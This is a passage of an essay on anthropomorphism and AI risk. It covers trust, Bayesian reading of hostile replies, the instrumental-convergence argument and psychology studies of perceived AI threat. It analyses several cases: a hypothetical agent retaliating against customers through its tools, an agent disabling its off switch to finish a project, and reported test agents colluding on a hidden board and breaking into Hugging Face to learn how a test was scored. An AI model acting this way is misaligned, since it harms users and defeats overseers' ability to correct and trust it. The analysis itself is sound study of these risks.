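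The best counterargument is that people can trust AI even though it has no goodwill, because trust doesn't require goodwill. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defines trust in an AI system as trust that it will keep to some contract, such as a guarantee to keep customers' data private. The trust is warranted if it comes from the system's actual ability to keep the contract. This is close to Hawley's account, in which trust depends on whether the other party has a commitment and will meet it. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) defends the philosopher Sam Baron's related claim that good enough inductive evidence can justify trusting a system even if nobody can explain how it works.

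The weak point in this reply is the commitment. A chatbot may write "I promise", but people can only hold the company that runs it to a promise. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) allows for this with a derived sense of trust, in which people trust the system by trusting those who built and tested it. Sanchez, Russo and Conover (2025) attribute trustworthiness to a network in which people still play a fundamental role, not to the machine alone. *Contextual Trust* (2023) goes further in treating machines themselves as objects of trust, arguing that a program or device can become so closely integrated with a person's own agency that its failure hurts in a way mere reliance cannot explain.

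This is partly a dispute about the word "trust", but the word affects what people expect. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) raises the concern that talk of "trustworthy AI" adds to the anthropomorphism that already distorts ideas of what AI can do. Someone who relies on a system expects it to do what its record or guarantees support. Goodwill is useful because it covers situations nobody anticipated, so someone who trusts a system as they would a friend expects it to behave well even where it has no record. Training might give a system a tendency to protect its users that carries over to new situations, which would provide some of the benefit of goodwill without any feeling. Researchers would need to test for this tendency, because a system could sound warm without having it.

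### A customer insults an AI agent

In a hypothetical case, an internet provider uses an AI agent, built on a language model, to manage customers' accounts. The agent can issue refunds, change contracts and add notes to a customer's file. A customer whose refund is late calls it stupid and useless. It answers, "I don't have to put up with this." The customer decides the agent is angry and starts to worry about the refund.

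If a human clerk had written that reply, the anger would have started with a perceived wrong. The agent's model can identify the insult in the text it processes, just as it could in a novel. The insult would threaten a clerk's dignity, but the agent may have nothing at stake, in which case it does not meet Frijda and colleagues' condition for emotion. But training may have left the model with a tendency to write what an offended employee would write, and that tendency could affect the agent's behaviour whether or not anything matters to it.

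The anger would also have an obvious target within this conversation. But the provider may be running thousands of copies of the agent for other customers at the same time, and the insult isn't in the text those copies process. If the customer starts a new conversation, it begins without the quarrel unless the provider's software carries something over.

The customer fears retaliation. The agent could retaliate only through its tools, for example by refusing a refund that was due or putting a false note in the customer's file. People in its training text often retaliate when insulted, so the agent might too. After Scott Shambaugh rejected an agent's code, the agent apparently attacked him in a blog post, which looks very much like retaliation. The provider can test for this by sending its agent the same requests many times, some worded politely and some rudely, and comparing the refunds.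 If rude customers get fewer, then "angry" correctly predicted the agent's behaviour, whatever the cause. The problem would also affect far more customers than one resentful clerk would, because all the copies run on the same model and would presumably share the tendency.

Outward signs of anger are less useful with AI agents than with people. An angry clerk who chooses their words carefully may still show it in their face or voice. A customer dealing with an AI agent has only its words, which the provider may have trained it to keep polite. Sofroniew and colleagues found that a model can write calm text while its internal activity linked to desperation is strong, so a calm reply does not rule out a state that affects what the agent does.

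The comparison with a person is most clearly wrong about cooling down. A clerk's heart rate and adrenaline would fall, and after lunch the insult would probably matter less. The agent has no body to calm down, and the passing of time does nothing by itself. If the customer leaves the conversation open and comes back after lunch, the model gets the same text it would have got a second later, including the insult. The insult may lose influence as the conversation gets longer, or drop out if the software shortens the history. If the customer starts a new conversation, the effect can vanish at once.

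If the agent writes "abusive customer" in the customer's file and the software adds that note to every later conversation, copies that never received the insult may treat the customer worse, even five years later. Verduyn and Lavrijsen found that human emotions last longer when people keep going over what happened. The agent doesn't go over the insult between conversations, but a stored note, which doesn't fade, could have a similar effect.

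An apology might well work, although for a different reason than it does with people. The model learned from exchanges in which apologies lead to friendlier replies, so "sorry, I was frustrated" makes a friendlier reply more likely, even if the agent doesn't value its relationship with the customer. But the apology affects only the conversation it appears in. The note stays until the agent or an employee deletes it, and an employee who knows how the system works would delete the note first.

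If the customer decided that the agent was hostile, they would expect it to harm them even in conversations without an insult, and probably to harm other customers too. Comparing rude requests with polite ones could miss this, since a hostile agent might treat both equally badly. The provider would have to check whether polite customers were getting what it owed them.

### How much a hostile or calm reply says about danger

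Often nobody runs such tests, and people have only the reply. How much it should change their estimate of danger depends on how often dangerous systems write hostile text and how often safe ones do. Here, a dangerous system is one that would do serious harm given the opportunity, and a run is one complete conversation or task. The figures below are invented. Suppose that 1% of systems are dangerous, and that hostile text appears in 4% of the runs of dangerous systems and 2% of the runs of safe ones.

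Take 10,000 systems and look at one run of each:

| | Hostile run | Calm run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| Safe systems | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All systems | 202 | 9,798 | 10,000 |

There are 202 hostile runs, and 4 of them come from dangerous systems. The chance that a system is dangerous, given one hostile run, is therefore 4 / 202, or about 1.98%. Given one calm run, it is 96 / 9,798, or about 0.98%. This is Bayes' rule, which for the hostile run reads:

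(0.01 × 0.04) / (0.01 × 0.04 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 0.0004 / 0.0202 ≈ 0.0198

The hostile run roughly doubled the estimated chance that the system is dangerous, because hostile text is twice as common in dangerous systems as in safe ones. The estimate is still low, because safe systems are so numerous that they produce 98% of the hostile runs. The calm run hardly changed the estimate, because dangerous systems are calm in 96% of their runs and safe ones in 98%. Dangerous systems could easily be calm that often, since a system doesn't have to be hostile to do harm.

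Hostile text might be a far stronger sign than this. It could be stronger because safe systems almost never produce it, or because dangerous systems usually do, and these have different consequences:

| Hostile runs, dangerous systems | Hostile runs, safe systems | Chance of danger after a hostile run | Chance of danger after a calm run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | 1.98% | 0.98% |
| 4% | 0.02% | 67% | 0.96% |
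| 80% | 2% | 29% | 0.21% |

In the middle row, a system that has one hostile run is more likely than not to be dangerous. A calm run is almost no evidence of safety, because dangerous systems are usually calm too. Calm is reassuring only in the bottom row, where a dangerous system would probably have been hostile. People who relax because a chatbot is always pleasant are implicitly assuming something like the bottom row. That may be a fair assumption about human acquaintances, at least when judging whether they have a short temper.

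More runs give stronger evidence if they are independent. With the original figures, 100 calm runs in a row would lower the estimate from 1% to about 0.13%. But a hundred similar, polite requests are not independent tests, and a system that stays calm whenever someone is checking could pass any number of them.

How much a hostile reply should change the estimate also depends on the circumstances. When Tantucci and Culpeper gave ChatGPT a part in a parking quarrel, a safe system might have been about as likely as a dangerous one to produce insults. If so, the insults are not evidence of danger or safety, and the estimate should stay at 1%. An insult in the middle of a routine coding task, like Yuanbao's, could be better evidence, since safe systems presumably produce those less often. To find out how much better, researchers would have to classify systems as safe or dangerous by their actions,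 ignoring their tone, and then count the hostile runs in each group.

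## The argument that AI can be dangerous without hating anyone

In the invented figures for hostile and calm runs, most dangerous systems were calm nearly all the time. Some researchers argue that an AI system could harm people while pursuing an ordinary goal, without feeling anything about them. This can seem odd, because people who set out to do serious harm usually have a motive such as anger, greed or cruelty, and a calm machine doesn't seem to have one. The best-known version of the argument begins as a warning against emotional intuitions, and sceptics have since used the same warning to argue against fears of AI.

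### Predicting other minds by imagining being them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, gave the warning in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He starts from biology. Suppose that a complex ability needs ten genes, and that each gene is present, independently, in half the population. Only one individual in 1,024 would have all ten. A gene that helps only alongside the other nine would hardly ever help, so evolution can't favour it until the others are common. Complex abilities therefore end up in almost every member of a species. Yudkowsky thinks this applies to emotions, and notes that people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise. Some psychologists dispute his further claim that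 people everywhere show these emotions with the same facial expressions, but his argument depends only on people being very alike.

Imagining yourself in someone else's place, the habit Epley and colleagues described, is a good shortcut for predicting people because this likeness makes your own brain a fair model of theirs. Our ancestors could rely on this shortcut because every powerful intelligence they met was human.

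People also use the shortcut on things that are not human. Someone who knows only that a system is "intelligent" can still imagine being it, and the prediction will include human emotions because a human did the imagining. Yudkowsky's example is Agent Smith, a computer program in the film *The Matrix*. Smith is cool and expressionless at first, but while interrogating a human prisoner he vents his disgust with humanity, and his face shows it as a person's would. Disgust probably evolved to keep animals away from disease, yet the film-makers gave it to a program, and few viewers probably found this strange.

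Yudkowsky thinks people make this mistake without any reasoning they could check. Covers of old science fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist probably never considered whether giant insects find women attractive. The woman looked attractive to the artist, so her attractiveness seemed to be a fact about her that any creature would notice. An insult can similarly seem offensive in itself, so people expect a chatbot to take offence without asking what in the chatbot would be offended.

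People may imagine a machine as humanlike even when they know it is different. Yudkowsky cites an experiment by Justin Barrett and Frank Keil in which participants firmly believed that God could be in several places and attend to several events at once, but retold stories about God as if he were in one place and did one thing after another. Another group got the same stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the Earth, and made the same kind of mistake, though less strongly. This is fairly good evidence that people imagine a computer as having human limits even when the story rules them out. It is only indirect evidence about how people imagine a computer's emotions, because the experiment did not test that.

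Yudkowsky expects the imagined emotions to be wrong because humans are a tiny part of the range of possible minds. He writes that two AI designs might be less similar to each other than a person is to a petunia. He also points to natural selection, which produces complex results without any mind. Until the 1960s, many biologists tried to predict it by asking what they would do in its place, and expected it to do all sorts of nice things. They were wrong, but calling natural selection cruel would have been just as wrong.

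Yudkowsky did not mean any of this to be reassuring. Friendliness is as much a human trait as hatred, and he thought one obvious route to catastrophe was for developers to mistakenly believe that their AI would be friendly.

A weak point in the argument is the step from possible minds to actual ones, because we can infer little from the range of possible designs about which ones companies choose to build. In 2008 it was reasonable to say that nobody had put human emotions into AI. But companies now train language models on human writing, and Sofroniew and colleagues found that one such model had acquired representations of emotions that affect its behaviour. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) also stresses that human minds are a small part of the range of possible minds, but he allows that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit human motives. Although a language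 model isn't a copy of anyone's brain, it isn't a random pick from all possible minds, because it is trained on human writing.

Yudkowsky's point about method still holds despite this objection. Imagining how insulted you would feel in Yuanbao's place gives you evidence about yourself, but it is evidence about Yuanbao only if you have a separate reason to think the two of you are alike in that respect.

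### Vengeful machines, mere machines and a chess champion

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Their online supplement *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* nonetheless rejects the argument that future AI systems will resent having worked hard without pay and take revenge. Vengefulness and a sense of fairness depend on particular circuits in the human brain, and a machine could be highly intelligent without anything similar. People can miss this because unpaid overwork seems outrageous in itself, just as the woman on the magazine cover seemed attractive in herself.

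They reject assuming such emotions "without further argument", but they allow for evidence, such as tests showing that a particular model sabotages its work after long, thankless tasks.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the opposite mistake mechanomorphism, which is the assumption that an AI must be rigid and literal like a stereotypical machine. Their example is the idea that an AI will blindly carry on with a task until it wipes out humanity, never knowing that people wanted something else. They agree about the outcome but reject this explanation. They argue that an AI that is good at predicting the world would know what its operators had meant, and they worry that it wouldn't care.

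People can make both mistakes at once. The machines in *The Matrix* are cold and logical, and so they find human emotion disgusting, even though disgust is itself an emotion.

Their main example of mechanomorphism is Garry Kasparov. In 1989, when he was world chess champion, an interviewer asked him whether a computer would ever hold the title. Two top grandmasters had already lost to computers, but Kasparov called the idea ridiculous. "A machine will always remain a machine," he said, meaning a tool to help players prepare. Real intelligence needed intuition and imagination, and he asked whether the interviewer could picture a machine writing a novel or conducting the interview. (Language models now do both.)

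In February 1996 Garry Kasparov played a match against IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue. In the first game the computer gave up a pawn for no immediate gain, to damage his position in a way that would matter only much later. Kasparov had thought that no computer would do this, and called it "a wonderful and extremely human move". He lost that game but won the match, mostly, he thought, by avoiding positions that gave the computer something concrete to calculate towards. He guessed that he had a few years left, but he lost a match to Deep Blue in 1997.

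Kasparov had assumed that a player needs a feel for the long-term strength of a position to make such a move. Deep Blue, which had no such feel, searched enormous numbers of possible continuations and scored the resulting positions with a fairly simple formula. The search was large enough for the scores to reflect the long-term damage. Deep Blue also had no love of chess and no wish to prove itself. A human player without those motives would probably give up chess, but Deep Blue didn't depend on them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare expecting it to play badly without them to expecting a robotic arm to fail because it has no blood.

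When Kasparov called the move "human", he judged its quality correctly but mistook its source. The word would have misled him if it had made him expect the computer to get nervous in a lost position. Picturing the computer as a machine was more useful and helped him win in 1996, but that picture was out of date within about a year. For judging AI risk, his mistake in 1989 is more worrying. People repeat it when they decide that an AI system has no ambition and conclude that it can't outplay ambitious people.

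### Sceptics make the same charge

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that people who fear AI are the ones anthropomorphising. The editor's introduction to his essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019) quotes him complaining that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". In the essay, he argues that being smart is different from wanting something. Human intelligence evolved through natural selection, which is competitive, so in people it comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources. He sees no law requiring every intelligent system to have those goals.

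In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun draw on neuroscience and AI research to argue that animals have survival instincts because those without them left fewer descendants. AI systems didn't go through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them. Among animals, too, the wish to dominate doesn't seem to come from intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. If intelligence produced the urge to dominate, it would be hard to explain why the females lack it. Zador and LeCun expect serious harm from AI, for example through weapons and lost jobs, but they don't expect AI to decide to take over.

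This is a good objection to the argument that AI will seek power because intelligent beings do. Yudkowsky made much the same objection eleven years earlier. He wrote that a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it doesn't follow that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes, because the superintelligence would also have to want to make them. He listed "AI could wipe out humanity, therefore we should not build it" as an example of the same fallacy. Both sides agree that an AI would need a motive as well as the ability to be dangerous, but they disagree about how unusual that motive would have to be.

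### Why an ordinary goal might be enough

The reply to the sceptics relies on instrumental goals, things worth pursuing because they help to achieve something else. It draws mainly on Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, and on Bostrom's paper. As a list of premises, it goes roughly like this:

1. Some AI systems will pursue goals, choosing their actions by how well they expect those actions to bring about a certain result.
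2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, such as money or computing power. If the goal lies in the future, it usually also helps to keep running until then.
3. A capable enough system will recognise this, and will try to gain resources and stay switched on unless something in its goals, its training or its surroundings stops it.
4. People need some of the same resources, and they may want to switch the system off.
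5. So a system that is powerful enough, and gives too little weight to people's interests, is likely to harm them.

One of Bostrom's examples of a possible goal for an AI is counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. An AI with only that goal would have a use for more sensors and computers. It would also have reason to keep running until it finished, and to stop anyone from changing its goal, because with a different goal it would leave the sand uncounted. None of this requires anger, a love of power, or any feeling about the island's residents.

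Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" and included self-protection and acquiring resources among them. Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests that the system feels an urge like hunger. He prefers to compare them to filling in a tax return. Hardly anyone has a drive to do that, but most people do it because not doing it would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

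The comparison with human urges can also lead to wrong predictions. A person who fears death wants their own body to survive. Bostrom points out that software can make exact copies of itself, so an AI might have no reason to protect any one copy as long as others would keep pursuing the goal. Someone watching for signs of fear could see an AI accept deletion calmly and conclude that it had no interest in continuing, when other copies were still running elsewhere.

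In a hypothetical case, an AI agent has to finish a project by Friday. It has a 90% chance of success if it keeps running and none if somebody switches it off, and there is a 10% chance that somebody will. Its chance of success is therefore 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, but would rise to 90% if it disabled the off switch. An agent that cared only about the project would disable it.

Now suppose that training has given the agent a penalty, *c*, for disabling the switch, on a scale where finishing the project is worth 1. The agent will disable the switch only if *c* is less than 0.09. If the chance of somebody switching it off were 50%, the gain from disabling the switch would be 0.45, and the penalty would have to be at least that large to keep the agent from interfering. This is one way to read Omohundro's statement that these tendencies will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Without any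 such penalty, the agent will disable the switch even if it doesn't fear it.

Zador and LeCun are probably right that AI has no inherited survival instinct, but the calculation does not assume one. To refute it, they would have to show that AI systems don't choose actions in this way, or that developers can reliably make *c* large enough.

### Where the argument could fail

Each of the premises can be challenged. The first assumes that AI systems have goals in a fairly strong sense, and it isn't clear that today's language models do. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation applies to goals that extend some way into the future. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has little to gain from staying switched on, but an agent that works on a project for a week has more. Even an agent may have inconsistent tendencies rather than a goal, and may work hard towards a result in one conversation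 and drop it in the next.

A sceptic could also say that the first premise is itself anthropomorphic, because an agent that holds on to one aim and works out the best way to achieve it looks a lot like a very determined person, or like the rational agent of economics textbooks. Yudkowsky partly agrees. He calls the separation of ability from motive useful but anthropomorphic, and prefers to speak of an "optimization process", something that steers towards particular results. His example is a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict the turns, but he can predict that they will end up at the airport. If the friend's house were somewhere else, the turns would be different but they would still get there. This suggests testing AI systems without reference to emotion, by putting different obstacles in a system's way and seeing whether it still arrives at the same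 result.

The second premise is limited to "almost any goal" because there are exceptions, such as an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, an example given in LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*. A subtler difficulty is defining what it means for resources to help. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and examines several that philosophers have proposed. The simplest is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. Buying a power station might make the sand-counter very slightly more likely to finish, but it would also take time away from counting. The argument requires the system to actually choose to buy the power station, and a slight benefit doesn't make that the best choice.

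On the third premise, companies do train models to accept correction, and this training raises *c* in the invented example. Experiments, not the argument itself, would have to show whether such training works reliably, including in situations that developers never tested.

Pinker's remaining objections concern power and care. He wrote in 2019 that without human cooperation, a superintelligent system would be "an impotent brain in a vat". That description fit the AI of the time, which he described as limited to narrow, well-defined problems, better than it fits today's. Companies now give AI agents access to computers and the internet. These agents still depend on hardware that people run, but they can do damage well before they can operate without human help.

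Pinker also calls stories of accidental catastrophe "self-refuting". They require people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to hand it control without testing it, and an AI brilliant enough to rearrange matter but too stupid to understand what people meant. The objection about the stupid AI works against the picture of AI as a runaway lawnmower, which Yudkowsky and Soares also reject, but not against their own worry about an AI that understands and doesn't care. Pinker's own point that being smart is not the same as wanting something makes such an AI easier to imagine. The objection about foolish people is stronger, because it depends on how carefully companies will behave, which nobody can work out from the nature of intelligence.

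### The case for comparing AI with people anyway

If the danger comes from goals, comparing AI with people might help after all, because people have goals too. Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher, argued this in *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. He lists properties that would make an advanced AI dangerous, including strong goal-directedness, competence, unpredictability and deceptiveness, and observes that humans have all of them. People already know that a capable person with their own agenda can be dangerous, whereas the five premises take some effort to follow and most people will never read them.

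Herd holds this view only weakly and sees its main risk, which is that someone who compares an AI agent to a person may expect it to have a conscience. Most people are harmless most of the time, partly because of social instincts that he thinks AI systems lack. He suggests telling people that AI will probably become more like humans in having goals and solving problems independently, but without the instincts that make humans care about each other.

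Listeners may not remember the second half of that message. One reader replied that some people have already fallen in love with their chatbots, and that human-like AI might make the public less worried. Another thought that people would react more strongly to a robot that threatened them at home than to any number of research papers. Herd answered that the overall effect is hard to predict. Both readers were talking about perceived threat, and a comparison could frighten or charm people without improving their predictions.

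The economist Tyler Cowen takes a similar position to Herd's. In *Anthropomorphizing AI?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), he largely agrees with a writer known as Roon, who thinks that avoiding anthropomorphism at all costs has become the greater danger and that picturing "guys living in computers" prepares people better for the future. Cowen adds that people should be very careful about talking this way in public.

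Herd and Yudkowsky disagree less than the title of Herd's post suggests. Yudkowsky objected to attributing human disgust and resentment to AI, while Herd mostly wants to attribute human-like planning, competence and deception to it. But ordinary descriptions don't separate these two groups of traits. Anyone who hears that an AI agent is like an ambitious new employee will probably expect it to cut corners to impress the boss and to feel embarrassed if caught. The first expectation may be useful, but the second needs its own evidence.

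### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 later joined the attack.

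METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a more mundane motive than the hostility that the word "attack" suggests. The agents seemed to be searching Hugging Face mainly to work out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Many of them had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway.

The emotional language in the case wasn't hostile either. When one agent found the message board, it wrote "OH MY GOD!", apparently delighted to have discovered other agents. Anyone watching for angry messages might have found this charming.

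The case fits the instrumental argument fairly well. The agents were trying to get a score, information about the scoring would help them get it, and another organisation's computers were in the way. The case fits the runaway lawnmower analogy poorly, since the agents recognised that the attack lay outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. It also counts against Pinker's confidence in testing, because the harm happened during a test.

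But a comparison with people would also have predicted this behaviour well. Students facing an impossible, high-stakes exam might well try to find out how the examiner awards marks, and some would cheat. The human comparison may even be better at predicting one of METR's findings, that some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the group. This is hard to predict if we assume that each agent pursues only its own score, although some of these agents believed their own chances were already spoiled and so had less to lose.

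METR based its judgement about motive largely on about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, and the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. An agent's stated reasons may also differ from what drove its behaviour. Passing a test is a far narrower goal than staying switched on indefinitely or controlling the world's resources, so the incident supports the modest parts of the instrumental argument better than the catastrophic ones.

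Still, the diagnosis matters in practice. If the agents had held a grudge against Hugging Face, OpenAI would have needed to find out what caused it and whom they might target next. If they wanted to pass an impossible test, removing the impossible tasks would remove much of the incentive to cheat, although the next test might give them another reason to do so.

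## How seeing a mind in AI changes how threatening it seems

Most people who worry about AI don't have records like the ones METR used to judge the agents at Hugging Face. When they hear that a system did something alarming, they picture the kind of mind that would do it. News stories and films often show that mind as both acting on its own initiative and having feelings. Companies tend to sell these qualities separately, in agents that carry out tasks with little supervision and companions that talk about their moods, so it is useful to know which quality makes AI seem dangerous.

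### A fictional assistant called Corion

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tried to separate autonomy, which they define as the capacity to govern oneself, from sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. Sentience is close to what Gray and colleagues called experience. Autonomy is close to agency but requires more, since a chess computer can plan and act without choosing its own goals.

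The researchers began with three pilot studies of 374 US adults, partly to find out what ordinary people mean by "autonomy" and "sentience". Participants connected autonomy with independence and making one's own choices. Their idea of sentience was less clear-cut, centring on emotions, pain and pleasure but also including self-awareness, human-like intelligence and free will, which they counted as part of autonomy too.

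In the four main experiments, 2,702 US adults read about Corion, an invented "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems and summarises information. Half of the 254 participants in the first experiment read that Corion "can turn themselves on at any time" and "acts completely independently from others in the world", and half read the opposite. Both groups then read an example in which a breeze cooled the room. The autonomous Corion switched itself on and read about wind and heat instead of doing its maths, while the other Corion stayed off until somebody needed a calculation.

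The second experiment, with 256 new participants, used the same breeze to describe sentience. In one version, Corion felt "intense pleasure" and stayed content for a long time, while in the other it felt nothing. In both experiments, all participants then read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime after its colleagues had stopped.

Participants then rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with three statements such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people". The statements concern AI in general, not Corion, which had done only harmless things such as reading about the weather. The experiments therefore measure whether a description of one assistant affects people's view of AI as a whole.

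Autonomy and sentience each raised perceived harm slightly, by about half a point on the seven-point scale (*d* = 0.28 and 0.32, respectively). Participants also answered three questions about banning advanced AI, including sentient AI and "AI-enhanced humans". Sentience increased support for these bans (*d* = 0.30), while autonomy had no clear effect (*d* = 0.12).

Sentience and autonomy look about equally threatening on these figures, but describing Corion as having one also raised ratings of the other. Participants who read that Corion had feelings rated its autonomy about 37 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those who read that it had none. Reading about autonomy raised its perceived sentience by about 30 points. People who found a sentient Corion worrying may have been worried by the autonomy they assumed came with its feelings, rather than by the feelings themselves.

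The third and fourth experiments dealt with this by telling every participant whether Corion was autonomous and whether it was sentient. Corion had one quality, both or neither, so some participants read about an assistant that enjoyed the breeze but could never turn itself on. The table gives the effects as *d*, and the values for the last two experiments are converted from the published test statistics.

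| Experiment | Participants | Autonomy on perceived harm | Sentience on perceived harm | Sentience on support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | not varied | not varied |
| 2 | 256 | not varied | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24 | no clear effect | −0.15 |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 | no clear effect | no clear effect |

Once participants knew how autonomous Corion was, its sentience no longer made AI seem clearly more harmful, but its autonomy still did. Sentience raised support for bans in one experiment, lowered it in the next and didn't change it in the last, which looks more like noise than a real effect.

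Pauketat and colleagues considered other explanations for the change. ChatGPT had come out before the third experiment, so the news about AI was different. The third experiment also explicitly labelled sentience and autonomy, which might have seemed odd to people who think of them as one thing. The fourth experiment dropped the labels and the effect of sentience on perceived harm did not return, so the labels are probably not the reason. Exploratory analysis of the fourth experiment supports the idea that sentience seems threatening mainly when people assume autonomy comes with it.

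The paper's summary is that autonomy raised perceived threat more than sentience did. I would put the evidence for that no higher than moderate.

In the fourth experiment, the effect of autonomy was 0.11 and barely significant (*p* = 0.043). It was not much bigger than the effect of sentience, which was about 0.06 in size and not significant. The contrast was much clearer in the third experiment, where the effect was 0.24 for autonomy and almost zero for sentience. The three effects of autonomy average about 0.16 when weighted by sample size. At that size, a randomly chosen reader of the autonomous description would rate AI as more threatening than a randomly chosen reader of the other description about 55% of the time.

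In a meta-analysis in the same paper, sentience changed people's reactions more overall than autonomy did, with average effects of 0.90 and 0.70. This is compatible with autonomy having the larger effect on threat, because the meta-analysis pools 42 effects on seven outcomes, including how much mind people saw in Corion and whether they noticed that it was autonomous or sentient.

Seeing a mind in a machine can evidently make people both more wary of machines and more considerate towards them. Participants who read about the autonomous Corion rated AI as more harmful, but they also agreed more strongly that AIs deserve respectful treatment (*d* = 0.44).

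### Robots that can ignore orders

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed people in the United States a video of robots performing various tasks. They presented the robots either as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, or as able only to follow commands. Viewers of the supposedly autonomous robots saw robots in general as a greater threat to jobs, resources and safety (realistic threat) and to what makes humans distinctive (identity threat).

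These viewers were also more opposed to robotics research, whereas Corion's autonomy had no clear effect on support for bans. This may be because a robot that can ignore an order gives people a better reason to stop the research than an assistant that leaves its task to read about wind. The bans in the Corion experiments also covered things like AI-enhanced humans, which someone worried about disobedient robots might not mind.

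The video experiment changed independence and disobedience together, although they are different. A self-driving car works without a driver, but its passengers still choose the destination. Fear of a machine that can override its instructions is closer to the concern of Bostrom and Omohundro, whose instrumental argument is about systems that resist correction and does not assume that those systems have feelings. To that extent, ordinary worries about AI match the ones behind the instrumental argument. But participants did not judge a real system in either experiment, so the results cannot show that they would recognise a dangerous one.

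### Whether a creepy machine is a threatening one

Earlier experiments seem to contradict the Corion results. In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) tried to explain the "uncanny valley", an idea the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970. Mori thought that people like robots more as the robots become more humanlike, but find them unnerving when they are almost human. Gray and Wegner suspected that the humanlike face was unnerving because it made people think the robot could feel.

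To test whether a machine's apparent mind unsettles people even when it has no face, researchers gave 45 people one of three descriptions of a supercomputer called the Delta-Cray. It was either "like a normal computer, but much more powerful", able to feel "hunger, fear and other emotions", or able to "independently execute actions", with self-control and the ability to plan ahead. Participants then rated how "uneasy", "unnerved" and "creeped out" they felt, from 1 to 5. Ratings averaged 3.27 for the computer with feelings, 1.36 for the one that could plan and act, and 1.22 for the ordinary one.

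In another of their experiments, people watched a 12-second video of Kaspar, a childlike robot, filmed either from the front or from behind, with only its wiring visible. People found the front view more unnerving (an average of 1.77 against 1.32). They also credited the robot with more capacity to feel when they could see its face, but no more capacity to plan. The averages are all near the bottom of the scale, so even the front view was only mildly unnerving on average.

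Gray and Wegner think that a feeling machine disturbs people because it violates a deep expectation that machines don't feel. If that is right, a person without feelings should be disturbing too. They showed 44 people a picture of a man and described him as normal, as unable to plan, or as unable to feel pain, pleasure or fear. People rated the man without feelings the most unnerving, at 2.88 on average, compared with 1.98 for the man who couldn't plan and 1.88 for the normal man.

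The Delta-Cray result needs some caution, because the difference between the feeling computer and the planning one works out at a *d* of about 3.7. Effects that large are very rare in psychology, and each group had only about 15 people. Later work supports the direction of the difference more than its size. In four online experiments, Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) also found that robots able to feel were eerier than robots able to plan ahead and control themselves. But the planning robots were eerier than robots that were only tools, so agency can be unsettling as well.

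These results can be reconciled with the Corion experiments if unease and perceived threat are different reactions. The unease questions measure how someone feels about one machine at that moment, while the harm questions measure what they believe AI in general may do, possibly to people who aren't born yet. People can find a waxwork creepy even though they know it will never do anything, and they might worry about software that sets their rent without finding it creepy.

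The two reactions overlap. *A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley's Independent and Dependent Variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2021) combined 72 studies that used 39 different measures of feeling. Ratings of how "threatening" and how eerie something looked showed some of the largest uncanny valley effects. A face that looks wrong therefore tends to look threatening too. But someone who calls a face threatening is reacting to that face, which is different from predicting that AI will harm future generations.

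Unease about a robot can also reflect a sensible worry. *Mind reading machines* reports two experiments, with 335 and 536 participants, in which people found robots that detect thoughts eerier than robots that detect emotions. A thought-detecting robot might well unsettle people because it could expose what they would rather keep private, which is a possible harm and not just a violated expectation.

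So feelings may make a machine creepy while autonomy makes it seem dangerous. This fits the results, but it depends on comparing experiments that were done years apart and used different questions about different machines. A better test would be to ask the same people both sets of questions after giving them the same description of Corion. If the distinction holds, unease is a poor guide to danger. A companion chatbot that talks about its loneliness could cause unease while doing nothing harmful, and a bland agent with access to a company's bank account might cause none.

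### Seeing hostility in a neutral face

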